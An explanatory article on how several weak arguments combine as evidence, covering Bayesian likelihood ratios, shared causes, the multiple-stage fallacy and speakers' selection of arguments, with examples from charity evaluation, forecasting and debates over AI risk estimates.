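# Many weak arguments versus one strong argument: when the number of arguments counts as evidence

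## What is the choice between many weak arguments and one strong one?

A person can support a claim with a single argument that nearly settles it, or with several arguments that each count for a little. A mathematical proof is the clearest example of an argument that settles a claim on its own. Historians, doctors and investors seldom have anything like a proof, and they often reason from several weaker arguments for the same conclusion. How much confidence those arguments can justify together is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief.

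The question also comes up in ordinary disputes, because a long list of points can inform listeners or just wear them down. In a Gish gallop, a speaker presents more poor arguments than an opponent has time to answer, so that the unanswered ones seem sound. An honest speaker with ten modest reasons can look much the same to an audience.

Two essays describe the choice. Both are by people who worked at GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends some of them to donors. Jonah Sinick argued in 2013 for relying on many weak arguments. A year later Holden Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, drew a related contrast between "sequence thinking" and "cluster thinking".

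### Measuring the strength of an argument

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim at 50% has even odds. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule that connects them: the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. With H for the claim and E for the evidence,

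$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not-}H)}$$

Suppose a listener gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, then sees evidence that would turn up 60% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so the odds go from 1:1 to 3:2 and the probability rises from 50% to 60%.

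A weak argument, in these terms, has a likelihood ratio only a little above 1, so it changes a reasonable listener's confidence only slightly. A strong argument has a ratio large enough to settle or nearly settle the question on its own. How large the ratio must be depends on how likely the listener thought the claim was beforehand. From even odds, a ratio of 99 produces 99% confidence. In the encyclopedia's example, an American chosen at random from those alive at the start of 2000 had a 0.87% chance of dying that year. Learning that the person was 75 or older multiplies the odds of death by about ten, but this raises the chance to only about 8%.

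### Sinick's case for many weak arguments

Sinick trained as a mathematician, and for years he looked for one relatively strong argument for or against each position that mattered to him. One question was whether donors should fund work on reducing the risks of AI. An argument strong enough to decide it depended on several inputs, including what kind of AI people would build by default, and his view on that kept changing as new evidence came in. The same thing happened with other important questions, and his opinions did not settle with time as he had hoped.

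Meanwhile he noticed that new information supported some other people's opinions on such questions more often than it supported his own. Their reasons seemed weak to him, some so weak that he could not see why anyone would mention them. He eventually concluded that these people relied on many independent weak arguments rather than any single one, and took the position that the arguments jointly favoured. Arguments are independent if, once we fix whether the claim is true, learning that one succeeds does not change how likely another is to succeed. Sinick calls the principle behind their approach consilience, the agreement of separate lines of evidence.

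His case study is the claim that a degree in a quantitative subject raises a person's expected earnings compared with a degree in another subject. He offers six arguments for it and then attacks each one.

1. Graduates in engineering, computer science, finance, economics and similar subjects earn more. They may also have had more ability to begin with, or better-connected families.
2. Outside medicine, law and management, the most visible high-paying jobs are in finance and software, and both need quantitative skills. High-school mathematics might be enough for them, though, and strict grading can hurt a later application to medical or law school.
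3. A degree in a subject that attracts intelligent people signals intelligence to employers. Applicants have other ways to show intelligence, and low grades give the opposite impression.
4. Teachers can mark quantitative work more objectively, so students get practice in testing their beliefs against the world. Earnings may depend more on social connections, which a heavy workload leaves little time to build.
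5. Most people think such degrees pay, and strong evidence to the contrary would probably have reached them. Conventional wisdom is often wrong, however, and here it probably comes from the raw correlation between degrees and pay.
6. Sinick's clever acquaintances enjoy attacking popular opinions, and he had never heard them attack this one. But contrarians get round to only a few of the opinions they could attack.

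None of the six arguments would persuade a sceptic alone. Sinick was still about 90% confident in the claim, which he thought was high enough to act on, because the counterarguments are largely unrelated. Somebody who rejects the claim has to suppose that all six arguments fail, mostly for separate reasons. Sinick put the chance of that at about 1.5% if the counterarguments are independent, though he admitted that they partly overlap.

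Sinick did not reach 90% by multiplying likelihood ratios, though one reader suggested that he should. For example, the correlation with earnings might start with a ratio of 2, reduced to 1.5 after allowing for native ability. Sinick replied that nobody can estimate such ratios that precisely, and that made-up numbers do harm because people anchor on them. Still, the reader's method describes how his habits changed fairly well. He used to treat an argument as nearly worthless once he had found a good counterargument, which amounts to cutting its ratio to 1, but now he still gives it some weight.

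For comparison, Sinick also wrote a single connected argument about degrees and pay. Many well-paid jobs need some quantitative skill. A student who lacks it can acquire it through the degree, and a student who has it may need the degree to convince employers. Both must weigh these gains against heavier work and lower grades. Sinick thought a first-year student would find this argument somewhat useful, but less so than the list. It leaves out evidence because it has no obvious place for conventional wisdom or the silence of his contrarian friends. Its steps are also so closely connected that an unexpected objection forces the reasoner to rethink the whole argument, which is the instability he had noticed in his views on AI.

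A strong argument would not have this trouble, since objections to it would rarely succeed. Sinick accepts this in principle, but he answers that outside mathematics and the hard sciences, arguments that look relatively strong are often much weaker than they appear, because the model behind them may be wrong in ways the reasoner has not thought of. He is reporting his experience. He did not track how accurate predictions were under the old method and the new one, and the people whose judgement he admired were people he happened to know.

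In a companion post, *Many Weak Arguments and the Typical Mind*, Sinick tries to explain why he took so long to notice that capable people rely on many weak arguments. He suggests that a long chain of reasoning needs writing down and makes a better story, so single strong arguments dominate what people read. Someone with a dozen small reasons usually mentions only one when asked, and the listener takes it for the whole case and concludes that the speaker reasons badly. Sinick agrees that a few weak arguments are worse than one relatively strong one, but he thinks people like himself had been mistaking "many" for "few". He therefore advises paying more attention to what capable people conclude than to the reason they happen to give. This advice also protects self-serving reasoners, because nobody can check reasons that stay unspoken. His belief that most capable people reason this way rests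 on acquaintances, his year at GiveWell, and hearsay about venture capitalists that he had not yet looked into.

### The dispute over Penrose

Sinick's other example caused more trouble. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that no computation could produce human consciousness, and has suggested that quantum effects in the brain play a part in it. Sinick had several fairly strong arguments against this and only one for it, that great physicists are often right. Earlier he would have simply concluded that Penrose was wrong, but now he wanted to allow a small probability that Penrose was right, since Penrose might have expressed a sound idea badly or others might have misquoted him. In discussion, Sinick accepted a figure of 0.5%, give or take a factor of ten.

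Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, objected that Penrose is in fact wrong, so the example shows the new method producing sympathy for an error. He added that anyone could generate many weak arguments against Penrose, and that Sinick had not bothered to count them. He also raised the likelihood ratio. Even if consciousness is computable, he thought it not very improbable that at least one famous physicist would write a widely panned book denying it, which would make the appeal to Penrose's standing a weak argument.

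The objection that Penrose is wrong is weak, because raising a negligible probability to half a per cent is compatible with his claim being false. Sinick compared it to wearing a seat belt on a journey that will probably end safely. The question about the likelihood ratio is a better objection, since it gives a reason to raise the probability only very slightly. Sinick replied that he had in mind the depth of Penrose's achievements, which went beyond anything his own acquaintances had done, more than authority as such. This does not fully answer the objection, because with enough deep thinkers in the world, one of them will sooner or later defend a mistaken theory of consciousness.

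Sinick then added a note to his post saying that the example illustrates a different point. He agreed that consilience counts against Penrose. His attitude had changed because of a rule about single arguments, which was to give some weight to any argument with a non-trivial chance of being right, even one that seems to fail under scrutiny. A person could follow that rule and never become confident of anything. In the discussion, Sinick separately made the bolder claim that four to eight independent weak arguments can be enough for confidence in a subtle judgement. Only the case study about degrees supports that claim.

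### Karnofsky's two charities

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Karnofsky imagines a donor choosing between Charity A, which vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B, which does basic research meant to improve the odds that humanity eventually colonises space.

Sequence thinking is his name for deciding by a single model that combines a best guess on each key question. The donor estimates the cost of a vaccination and the deaths it prevents, and calculates lives saved per dollar for Charity A. The donor then cuts this figure by 50% because costs may be understated and evidence overstated, and cuts the remainder by another 50% for doubts about the organisation. For Charity B, the donor multiplies the improvement in the odds of colonisation by the value of colonisation in lives, and divides by the cost. The donor cuts this figure in four successive steps,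 by 95% because the calculation is speculative, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts prefer Charity A, and 95% because charities like A have the better record. These corrections leave a quarter of the estimate for A and one part in 8,000 of the estimate for B. Charity B still wins if its uncorrected estimate was more than 2,000 times as high as A's, which it can easily be when it includes a guess about the population of other planets.

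Cluster thinking means deciding by weighing the conclusions of several models and limiting the weight of the uncertain ones. A donor who thinks this way uses the same facts and sums, but treats the calculation for Charity A as a major point in its favour, because that calculation is unlikely to be badly wrong, and the one for Charity B as a minor point in B's favour. Expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities all favour A, and the donor is fairly confident in each, so the donor chooses A.

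Karnofsky describes the uncertain models as "sandboxed". He gives a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty no more weight than an equally shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. He weights arguments by robustness, which is roughly the chance that a conclusion would survive more information and better thinking. So he can tell someone that he sees no problem with their reasoning but won't place much weight on it unless they reduce the uncertainty.

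The idea has a mathematical version. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, starts with two bets that each pay $100. One pays if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays if a business he knows little about goes public, which he guesses at 60% and marks down to 50% for caution. Both have an expected value of $50, but he trusts the figure for the coin and does not trust the other. He therefore attaches to each model's estimate $e_i$ a standard deviation $u_i$, which measures how far the estimate might move if he improved the model. For models with normally distributed, uncorrelated errors, the combined estimate is

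$$\frac{\sum_i e_i/u_i^2}{\sum_i 1/u_i^2}$$

If the record of similar charities suggests a value of 10, with a standard deviation of 5, and a speculative calculation suggests 1,000, with a standard deviation of 1,000, the combined estimate is about 10.02. If both speculative figures rise to a million, the combined estimate falls to almost exactly 10, so the more extravagant claim moves the donor less. This cap on the influence of extravagant claims depends on Karnofsky's judgement that, in practice, the largest estimates are also by far the most uncertain. If the speculative estimate rises to a million while its standard deviation stays at 1,000, the combined estimate jumps to about 35.

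### Better decisions, and an odd result

Karnofsky expects better decisions from cluster thinking for several reasons. The simplest is that one missing or badly estimated number can ruin the result of a single calculation. The economist Robin Hanson set out ten conditions that together imply a decision to sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. If one of those probabilities should have been one in 100,000, the result is worthless. Karnofsky argues that successful forecasters combine models so that no single outlier can dominate the answer. He also imagines a drunk person who has found an impressive argument for jumping from a height. That person should distrust the argument because they are drunk, and their judgment will be just as impaired when they try to calculate a correction. A fixed limit on how much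 strange arguments can influence them is safer. Karnofsky relies on considerations and analogies and does not test the two methods on the same decisions. He notes that he is defending cluster thinking in a cluster-like way.

Karnofsky prefers sequence thinking for discussion and for generating new ideas, and he believes the world has a greater shortage of it than of cluster thinking. A chain of explicit steps lets other people find the step they dispute. It also lets a thinker set conventional wisdom aside temporarily to see where an idea leads. Karnofsky says he first resisted several conclusions he now considers extremely important, including the greater cost-effectiveness of aid to poor countries, because they looked like naive chains of logic. So he explores with sequence thinking and makes the final choice with cluster thinking. GiveWell also still uses explicit models, and its staff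 make corrections within them. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes sceptical adjustment of key inputs as their main guard against overestimating the option that looks best.

Capping the weight of each argument has a drawback, which Karnofsky concedes. "Charity A seems like the better organization" can weigh as much as the claim that Charity B's goal is 200 billion times as important, depending on how robust each consideration is. Robert Wiblin gave an example in a comment on the GiveWell post. Donors who believe that the solar system is all there is narrowly prefer a charity with no bearing on space. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger, but the donors' preference stays the same because the case for colonisation already had the maximum weight. Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking fails less often than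 sequence thinking, but that its failures occur in the cases where the most is at stake.

Karnofsky denied that ignoring the astronomers would necessarily be a mistake. Another commenter, Nick Beckstead, wanted a procedure in which an imaginable route to a nuclear meltdown could outweigh worries about rudeness or company policy. Karnofsky clarified that an argument's certainty sets only an upper limit on its weight. A moderately certain argument can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and only an extraordinarily uncertain one must always carry little weight. The meltdown argument can therefore outweigh the other worries if the danger is reasonably well understood. Wiblin's worry remains for a danger that somebody can barely describe, because the limit still keeps the argument's weight small.

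Karnofsky lists Sinick's idea among those that overlap with his own, but Sinick is mainly concerned with what to believe, while Karnofsky is concerned with what to do. Sinick's six arguments bear on one claim and together give a degree of confidence in it. Karnofsky promises "better decisions" as distinct from "correct beliefs", and his donor can choose Charity A without any opinion on how likely space colonisation is or how good it would be. A person could therefore use Sinick's method to estimate each probability and then put the results into the kind of single calculation that Karnofsky distrusts. Wiblin's objection would not apply to that person, because it concerns the size of the stakes, and the probability that a claim is true does not depend on how much it would matter.

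## When do weak arguments add up to strong evidence?

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, then hears two independent arguments for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The odds become 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25:1, which is a probability of 69%. Six such arguments multiply the odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, and raise the probability to 92%. Ten raise it to 98%.

Arguments against the claim cancel arguments for it. If each argument for the claim multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each argument against it divides them by 1.5, then ten for and four against move a listener from 50% to 92%, the same as six for and none against. A listener who began at 1% would reach only about 10%.

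Multiplying the ratios in this way is correct only if the arguments are independent. For two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, and a claim H, the rule that always holds is

$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2\mid H)}{P(E_1, E_2\mid \text{not-}H)}=\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \text{not-}H)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1, H)}{P(E_2\mid E_1, \text{not-}H)}$$

The last fraction is how much E₂ adds for someone who already knows E₁. If the two are independent, the fraction equals the ratio for E₂ alone. If E₂ only repeats E₁, the fraction equals 1 and the second argument adds nothing. In Sinick's list, the conventional wisdom about degrees probably comes from the same earnings figures as his first argument, so most of its weight has already been counted.

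### Arguments with a shared cause

In the discussion of his essay, Sinick gave the example of an investor considering a start-up. The sector is growing, the investor's colleagues like it, the project looks good on its merits, and impressive people are moving into the field. A bubble would explain all four of these seemingly separate reasons to invest. The growth would be part of the bubble, the colleagues would have failed to notice it, the ideas feeding it would have influenced the investor's view of the project, and the impressive people would be following everyone else. Sinick's hunch was that when sophisticated people go wrong with many weak arguments, something like this is usually the reason.

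Even a small chance of a shared cause does a lot of damage. Suppose each argument comes out in favour of a claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Let q be the chance that a shared cause, such as a bubble, makes all n arguments favourable either way. The likelihood ratio of n favourable arguments is then

$$\frac{q+(1-q)\,0.6^n}{q+(1-q)\,0.4^n}$$

For six arguments, the ratio falls from 11.4 to 4.0 if q is 1%, and to 1.37 if q is 10%. A single argument has a ratio of 1.39 when q is 10%, so adding the other five slightly weakens the evidence. The table gives the confidence of a listener who starts at 50%.

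| Favourable arguments | No shared cause | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 58% |
| 3 | 77% | 75% | 65% |
| 6 | 92% | 80% | 58% |
| 10 | 98% | 61% | 51% |

Confidence falls in the lower rows because weak arguments seldom all agree by chance. If the claim is false, six independent arguments all favour it only 0.4% of the time. A shared cause with a 1% chance is more than twice as likely, so it is the better explanation when all six agree and are wrong. With q at 1%, confidence peaks at 81% after five arguments, and further agreement lowers it.

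Some disagreement can therefore make a case stronger. If five of the six arguments favour the claim and one opposes it, the listener knows the shared cause was not at work, because it would have made all six favourable. The ratio is then 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, which is higher than the 4.0 from six unanimous arguments.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues calculated in *Too good to be true* (2016) that the same thing can happen with witnesses at a police line-up. They used a figure from earlier experiments, that witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and estimated that witnesses pick an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also supposed that 1% of line-ups are biased, so that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the chance of guilt is 50% to begin with, no number of unanimous witnesses raises it to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased,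 ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in the Talmud, under which the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, acquitted a defendant whom its judges unanimously found guilty.

These results depend on a shared cause that makes the evidence completely uninformative. In a related example, Gunn and colleagues consider a fault that makes a test of a Roman pot's clay less accurate but not useless. As favourable results accumulate, confidence first falls towards 50%, because the fault becomes more likely, and then climbs towards certainty. An investor in a bubble might likewise learn something from a good project, but would need many more good signs than usual.

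### Reasons that weaken each other

Two reasons can also be weaker together than either is alone. Henry Prakken, who studies the logic of legal argument, calls the combining of reasons for one conclusion "accrual". His paper *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* uses an example in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging. For some runners, though, rain on a hot day is less unpleasant than either heat or rain alone, and a few might enjoy it enough to go out because of it.

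Those are reasons for acting, but evidence can behave the same way. Prakken mentions two witnesses from a group whose members are more likely to confirm each other's statements when the statements are false. Suppose each witness would make a certain statement 60% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. If it is true, they speak independently, so both make it 36% of the time. If it is false, the second witness backs up the first 90% of the time, so both make it 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, of the time. Each testimony alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but together they have a ratio of 1. If the second witness backed up a falsehood more than 90% of the time, their agreement would count against the statement. Prakken concludes that there is no general way to calculate the strength of a combination from the strengths of its parts.

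He also argues that a flawed reason should not be combined with the others. If the window is wet because someone was cooking, rain no longer counts as a reason against jogging. He would test each reason separately, discard those that fail and weigh the rest together. Sinick seems to break this rule when he gives an argument some weight even after finding a good counterargument. The two approaches are compatible if the counterargument is itself uncertain, since cooking that might have wetted the window makes rain less likely without ruling it out. Prakken was modelling quick, commonsense reasoning with coarse judgements, in which a reason either counts or doesn't.

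### Cumulative, conjunctive and disjunctive arguments

So far, every argument has been evidence about the same claim, but a list of points can also support a conclusion by logically combining different claims. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), which covers the structured arguments engineers use to justify confidence in a system, separates the two. It uses "fusion" for combining several sources of evidence about one claim. This is a cumulative case, and the likelihood ratios multiply if the sources are independent. Logical combinations of different claims need different arithmetic.

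A conjunctive argument needs all its premises to be true. The probability that all are true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A disjunctive argument needs only one true premise, and the probability that it has at least one is 1 minus the probability that all its premises are false. If the premises are independent, the probability that all are false is the product of their individual probabilities of being false.

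People can confuse a cumulative case with a disjunctive argument. Sinick's 1.5% is 0.5⁶, the chance that all six of his arguments fail if each has a 50% chance of failing. This would equal the chance that the claim is false only if any one surviving argument proved the claim, and if the claim were certain to be false when all six failed. Neither condition holds. A listener who started at 50% and saw all six arguments fail would be back at 50%. If three survived, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the listener would reach 77%, leaving a 23% chance that the claim is false.

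### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver also used the product 0.5⁶ to estimate Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to get through, gave each a probability of 50%, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

Yudkowsky, writing when Trump had passed four of the stages, called this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. His main complaint was that people multiply the probabilities the stages seem to have at the outset, when they should ask how likely each stage is given that all the earlier ones have gone well. A Trump who had won the early primaries was a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August, and it is hard to judge in advance how much such a surprise should change one's view. People also forget that there may be other routes to the outcome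 that skip some of the stages, though Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's case. Finally, since people prefer to give middling probabilities, anybody can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do this.

Unlikely things happen, so Trump's victory does not refute the 2% estimate, and Yudkowsky allowed that a low initial estimate might have been reasonable. The last two stages provide better evidence. Silver's method gave Trump a 25% chance of passing both, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky split this into roughly 90% for winning enough delegates and 80% for then winning the convention, figures that would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. Replacing Silver's 25% with 74% raises the original estimate from 1.6% to 4.6%, even if the first four stages stay at 50% each.

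Yudkowsky's worst example was an estimate by Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out alternative routes because one route seemed far more likely than any other. He resented the suggestion that his scepticism was motivated, since he would have loved cryonics to work. He also wanted to see more cases of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anybody called it a fallacy. Another reader pointed out that it is hard to condition properly on about thirty steps. If everything went well for frozen bodies for decades, cryonics would probably have become popular, which would also make revival technology more likely.

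The method also has defenders with practical experience. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research project, recalled that its top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time and that nobody thought the results inaccurate. There are no scores comparing these forecasts with ones made in other ways, but those forecasters did have good records. Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, and the dispute is over whether people can estimate them accurately.

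### The same mistake in reverse

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the political commentator Richard Hanania argues that people who expect AI to kill everyone are wrong if even one good objection to their view is correct. He supposes there are ten objections, each with a 20% chance of being true, and calculates that the chance of at least one being true is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. This calculation assumes the objections are independent. If they are either all true or all false, the chance is only 20%.

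The effect of dependence is easiest to see with two events, A and B:

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)P(B)+c$$
$$P(A\text{ or }B)=P(A)+P(B)-P(A)P(B)-c$$

Here c is the covariance, which is zero if the events are independent and positive if each makes the other more likely. Positive dependence raises both the chance that both events happen and the chance that neither does, so the independence formula is too low for a conjunction and too high for a disjunction. Six stages at 50% each have a joint probability of 1.6% if they are independent and 50% if they always go the same way. Mutually exclusive objections have the opposite effect. If there are five at 20% each, one of them must be true.

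Hanania also tried a real list of eight views, with probabilities that he admitted he had made up. They included diminishing returns to intelligence (25%), alignment being fairly trivial (30%), AI seeking power only if someone programs it to (25%), research stagnating (35%) and a basic mistake about what intelligence is (35%). The other three got 10% each. The independence formula gives an 88% chance that at least one view is true, which leaves a 12% chance that the pessimists are right. Hanania noticed that the view about seeking power might be part of the one about alignment, and that the views on diminishing returns and the nature of intelligence were similar. If we drop the less probable view in each pair, the 88% falls to 78%, and the chance that the pessimists are right nearly doubles to 22%.

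Hanania was not much troubled by the overlap, because he thought there were more ways to split the objections than to merge them, and that spelling out each way of solving alignment would make the pessimists' case look worse. But splitting a possibility does not make it more likely. If easy alignment has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one of ten ways of achieving it works should still be 30%. Someone who gives each way a modest-looking 10% and treats them as independent gets 65%. This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, because middling probabilities push the total up instead of down. One commenter used the same method against Hanania by imagining a long list of ways AI could kill everyone, any one of which would be enough.

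Hanania's formula also assumes that any one of the eight views, if true, would be enough to prevent disaster, which is doubtful for some of them. Competing AIs that keep one another in check might help humanity, for example, but Hanania himself says they could also create dangers. An objection that only makes disaster less likely belongs in a cumulative case, where a likelihood ratio measures its strength.

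### Staged estimates of AI risk

The dispute over stages resumed after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and listed five ways humanity might escape. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds such AI, 70% that ordinary training makes it safe, 70% that better methods succeed if ordinary training does not, 60% that people see a warning and shut it down, and 20% that it could not defeat humanity anyway. Disaster requires all five to fail, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. This calculation has the same structure as Hanania's, but the blogger said each probability was conditional on the earlier escapes having failed.

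In his reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes good but argued that the blogger had not really imagined the failures he was conditioning on. For instance, the blogger's reasons for optimism about better methods included steering an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, but that stage assumes this kind of training has already failed. If correcting this error lowered the chance that better methods succeed from 70% to 40%, the final figure would double to 5.2%.

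Harms suggested merging the two stages on training and better methods into one with a 91% chance of success. The product stays the same, since 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, but merging is a useful check because anyone who would hesitate to give the combined stage 91% should not have given each separate stage 70%. Harms also showed that multiplying stages together can produce alarming numbers as easily as reassuring ones. Someone who, for lack of a better estimate, gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years gets a 63% chance of extinction.

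He then applied the blogger's method to the 60% chance of a successful shutdown. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and keep the technology banned. At 80% each, the chance of all five is about a third. But this is open to Harms's objection, because people would also notice an AI frightening enough to unite governments. The blogger's defence was that mistakes are possible in both directions, since people often forget to multiply when an argument does need several things to be true.

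Liam Robins's *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025) combines stages with a cumulative case. Robins went through eleven possible reasons why AI might not destroy humanity and arrived at a 30.63% chance that it would. He then multiplied this by three "Bayes factors", another name for likelihood ratios, to get 2.76%: 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because forecasters with excellent records were unworried, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried too. Likelihood ratios should multiply the odds rather than the probability, which would give 3.8%. Because the three factors multiply to 0.09, applying them to the probability could not have given more than 9%, even if the eleven reasons had left doom certain. The factors are probably not independent either, since a good forecaster would already have taken the failed predictions into account.

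A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) decided that his use of Bayes factors had been completely wrong. He dropped two of them and replaced the one for forecasters with a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to their figure of 0.88% and 40% to his own staged estimate. He admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. This method is closer to Karnofsky's cluster thinking. By his later account, his staged estimate had risen only from 37.5% to 42.2% over the year, while his final figure rose from 3.38% to 17.42%, so most of the increase came from changing how he combined the arguments.

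## How does a speaker's selection of arguments change what their number shows?

Suppose a speaker checks 20 independent considerations that bear on a claim. Each comes out in favour with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Six come out in favour, and the speaker reports those six and keeps quiet about the rest. A listener who takes them at face value goes from 50% to 92%. A listener who knows that the speaker checked 20 can work out that the other 14 went against the claim, so the correct multiplier for the odds is

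$$1.5^{6}\times\left(\frac{1}{1.5}\right)^{14}=1.5^{-8}\approx\frac{1}{26}$$

This listener's probability for the claim should fall from 50% to just under 4%, even though all six arguments were honest and independent. Ten favourable arguments from the same speaker would leave the odds unchanged, and it would take at least eleven to raise them.

Listeners seldom know how many considerations a speaker checked. Suppose the speaker is equally likely to have checked only the six or to have checked 20, whether or not the claim is true. Confidence in the claim should then fall from 50% to 29%, because finding six supporting considerations out of 20 when the claim is false (12%) is more likely than finding six out of six when it is true (5%).

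Some speakers keep looking for arguments until they have enough. If a columnist needs six arguments and can always find six, whether or not the claim is true, then finding six has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence for the claim. Readers can still learn from the arguments' content, since some may be better than a columnist could have found for a false claim. If the columnist would give up after 20 considerations, the number is weak evidence. The search would succeed 99.8% of the time if the claim were true and 87% of the time if it were false, which raises a reader's probability that the claim is true from 50% to 53%.

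### Finding arguments for a favoured side

In the discussion of Sinick's essay, a commenter called Unnamed objected that people can easily come up with weak arguments for the side they favour, whereas wanting a claim to be true doesn't make it easier to find a rigorous argument for it. People can also ignore weak arguments on the other side more easily than a strong one. Even people with no strong motive hear a biased sample. Someone whose friends are all "Blues" hears many weak arguments for Blue positions and few for Green ones. Unnamed thought this person would be more likely to escape a mistaken Blue position if they ignored the count and compared the best argument on each side, preferably after improving the Green one as much as possible. The improvement matters because the best of ten Blue arguments this person has heard will usually be stronger than the best of two Green ones.

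Sinick agreed that selection was a serious weakness and recommended combining the two approaches. He meant that people should list the weak arguments on both sides and weigh them together, not choose a position, think up some reasons for it and conclude that it was true. When the stakes are high, he added, they should ask opponents for their arguments. This can recover the 14 considerations that the speaker kept quiet about, but only if the opponents have looked for arguments too. If nearly everyone who studies a question is a Blue, asking the few Greens will not produce a balanced list.

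Readers noticed that Sinick's list about quantitative degrees contained objections to his six arguments but no separate arguments against the claim. He replied that this is what one should expect if the claim is true, and that he was open to hearing such arguments but nobody had offered any. The fact that readers offered none is some evidence for the claim, but they were discussing a method of reasoning and had little reason to look for data on graduates' pay.

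Another commenter doubted that a person's ability to find a weak argument for a position depends more on whether it is true than on whether they believe it. Sinick suggested asking what the world would look like if the claim were true, writing down four to eight independent predictions, and then checking them. Someone who fixes the predictions in advance has to count the failures. Suppose there are six predictions, each with a 60% chance of success if the claim is true and 40% if it is false, and four succeed. The two failures cancel two of the successes, so confidence rises from 50% to only 69%. Reporting only the four successes would seem to justify 84%. People who know the subject well can still abuse the method by choosing predictions they already expect to succeed.

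### Why a weak argument can count against a claim

If a prosecutor calls a single witness who has only circumstantial evidence, jurors may think the defendant is less likely to be guilty than they did before. This is an example of the weak evidence effect. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) argue that it arises because listeners, such as these jurors, expect a speaker to present the strongest evidence available, so weak testimony suggests that the prosecutor has nothing better.

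The Stick Contest is a game used to test this. A judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, is more or less than five inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each reveals one to the judge. The judge knows that one contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other wins if the judge says "shorter".

Suppose the lengths are whole numbers of inches, all equally likely, and the "longer" contestant reveals a six-inch stick. If the contestant chose it at random, the chance that the average is above five inches rises from 47% to 54%. If the contestant always shows the longest stick, none of the others is longer than six inches, so the chance falls below 3%.

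Barnett and his co-authors also model contestants who are biased to a lesser degree. The probability that a contestant shows stick *u* is proportional to

$$L(u)^{\beta}$$

where L(u) is how confident a trusting judge would be in the contestant's side after seeing that stick. If β is 0, the contestant picks at random, and if β is very large, the contestant always picks the best stick. The higher the judge thinks β is, the longer a stick must be to help the "longer" side.

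In the experiment, 723 participants first said which of five example sticks each contestant would show. Then, acting as judges, they saw a stick and rated their belief on a 100-point scale, with 50 as neutral. Two thirds had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw the weakest supporting stick, only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, their average belief in that contestant's side was 34.7. Among the other participants, the average was 50.1, almost exactly neutral.

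Barnett and colleagues predicted this pattern, but they did not assign participants' expectations at random. The participants who expected weaker evidence may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid, although the researchers used attention checks and asked for written explanations. Everyone also played the contestant before playing the judge, which may have made them think about the contestants' motives more than jurors normally would. The model that allowed for each participant's expectations fitted the judgements best, but only narrowly.

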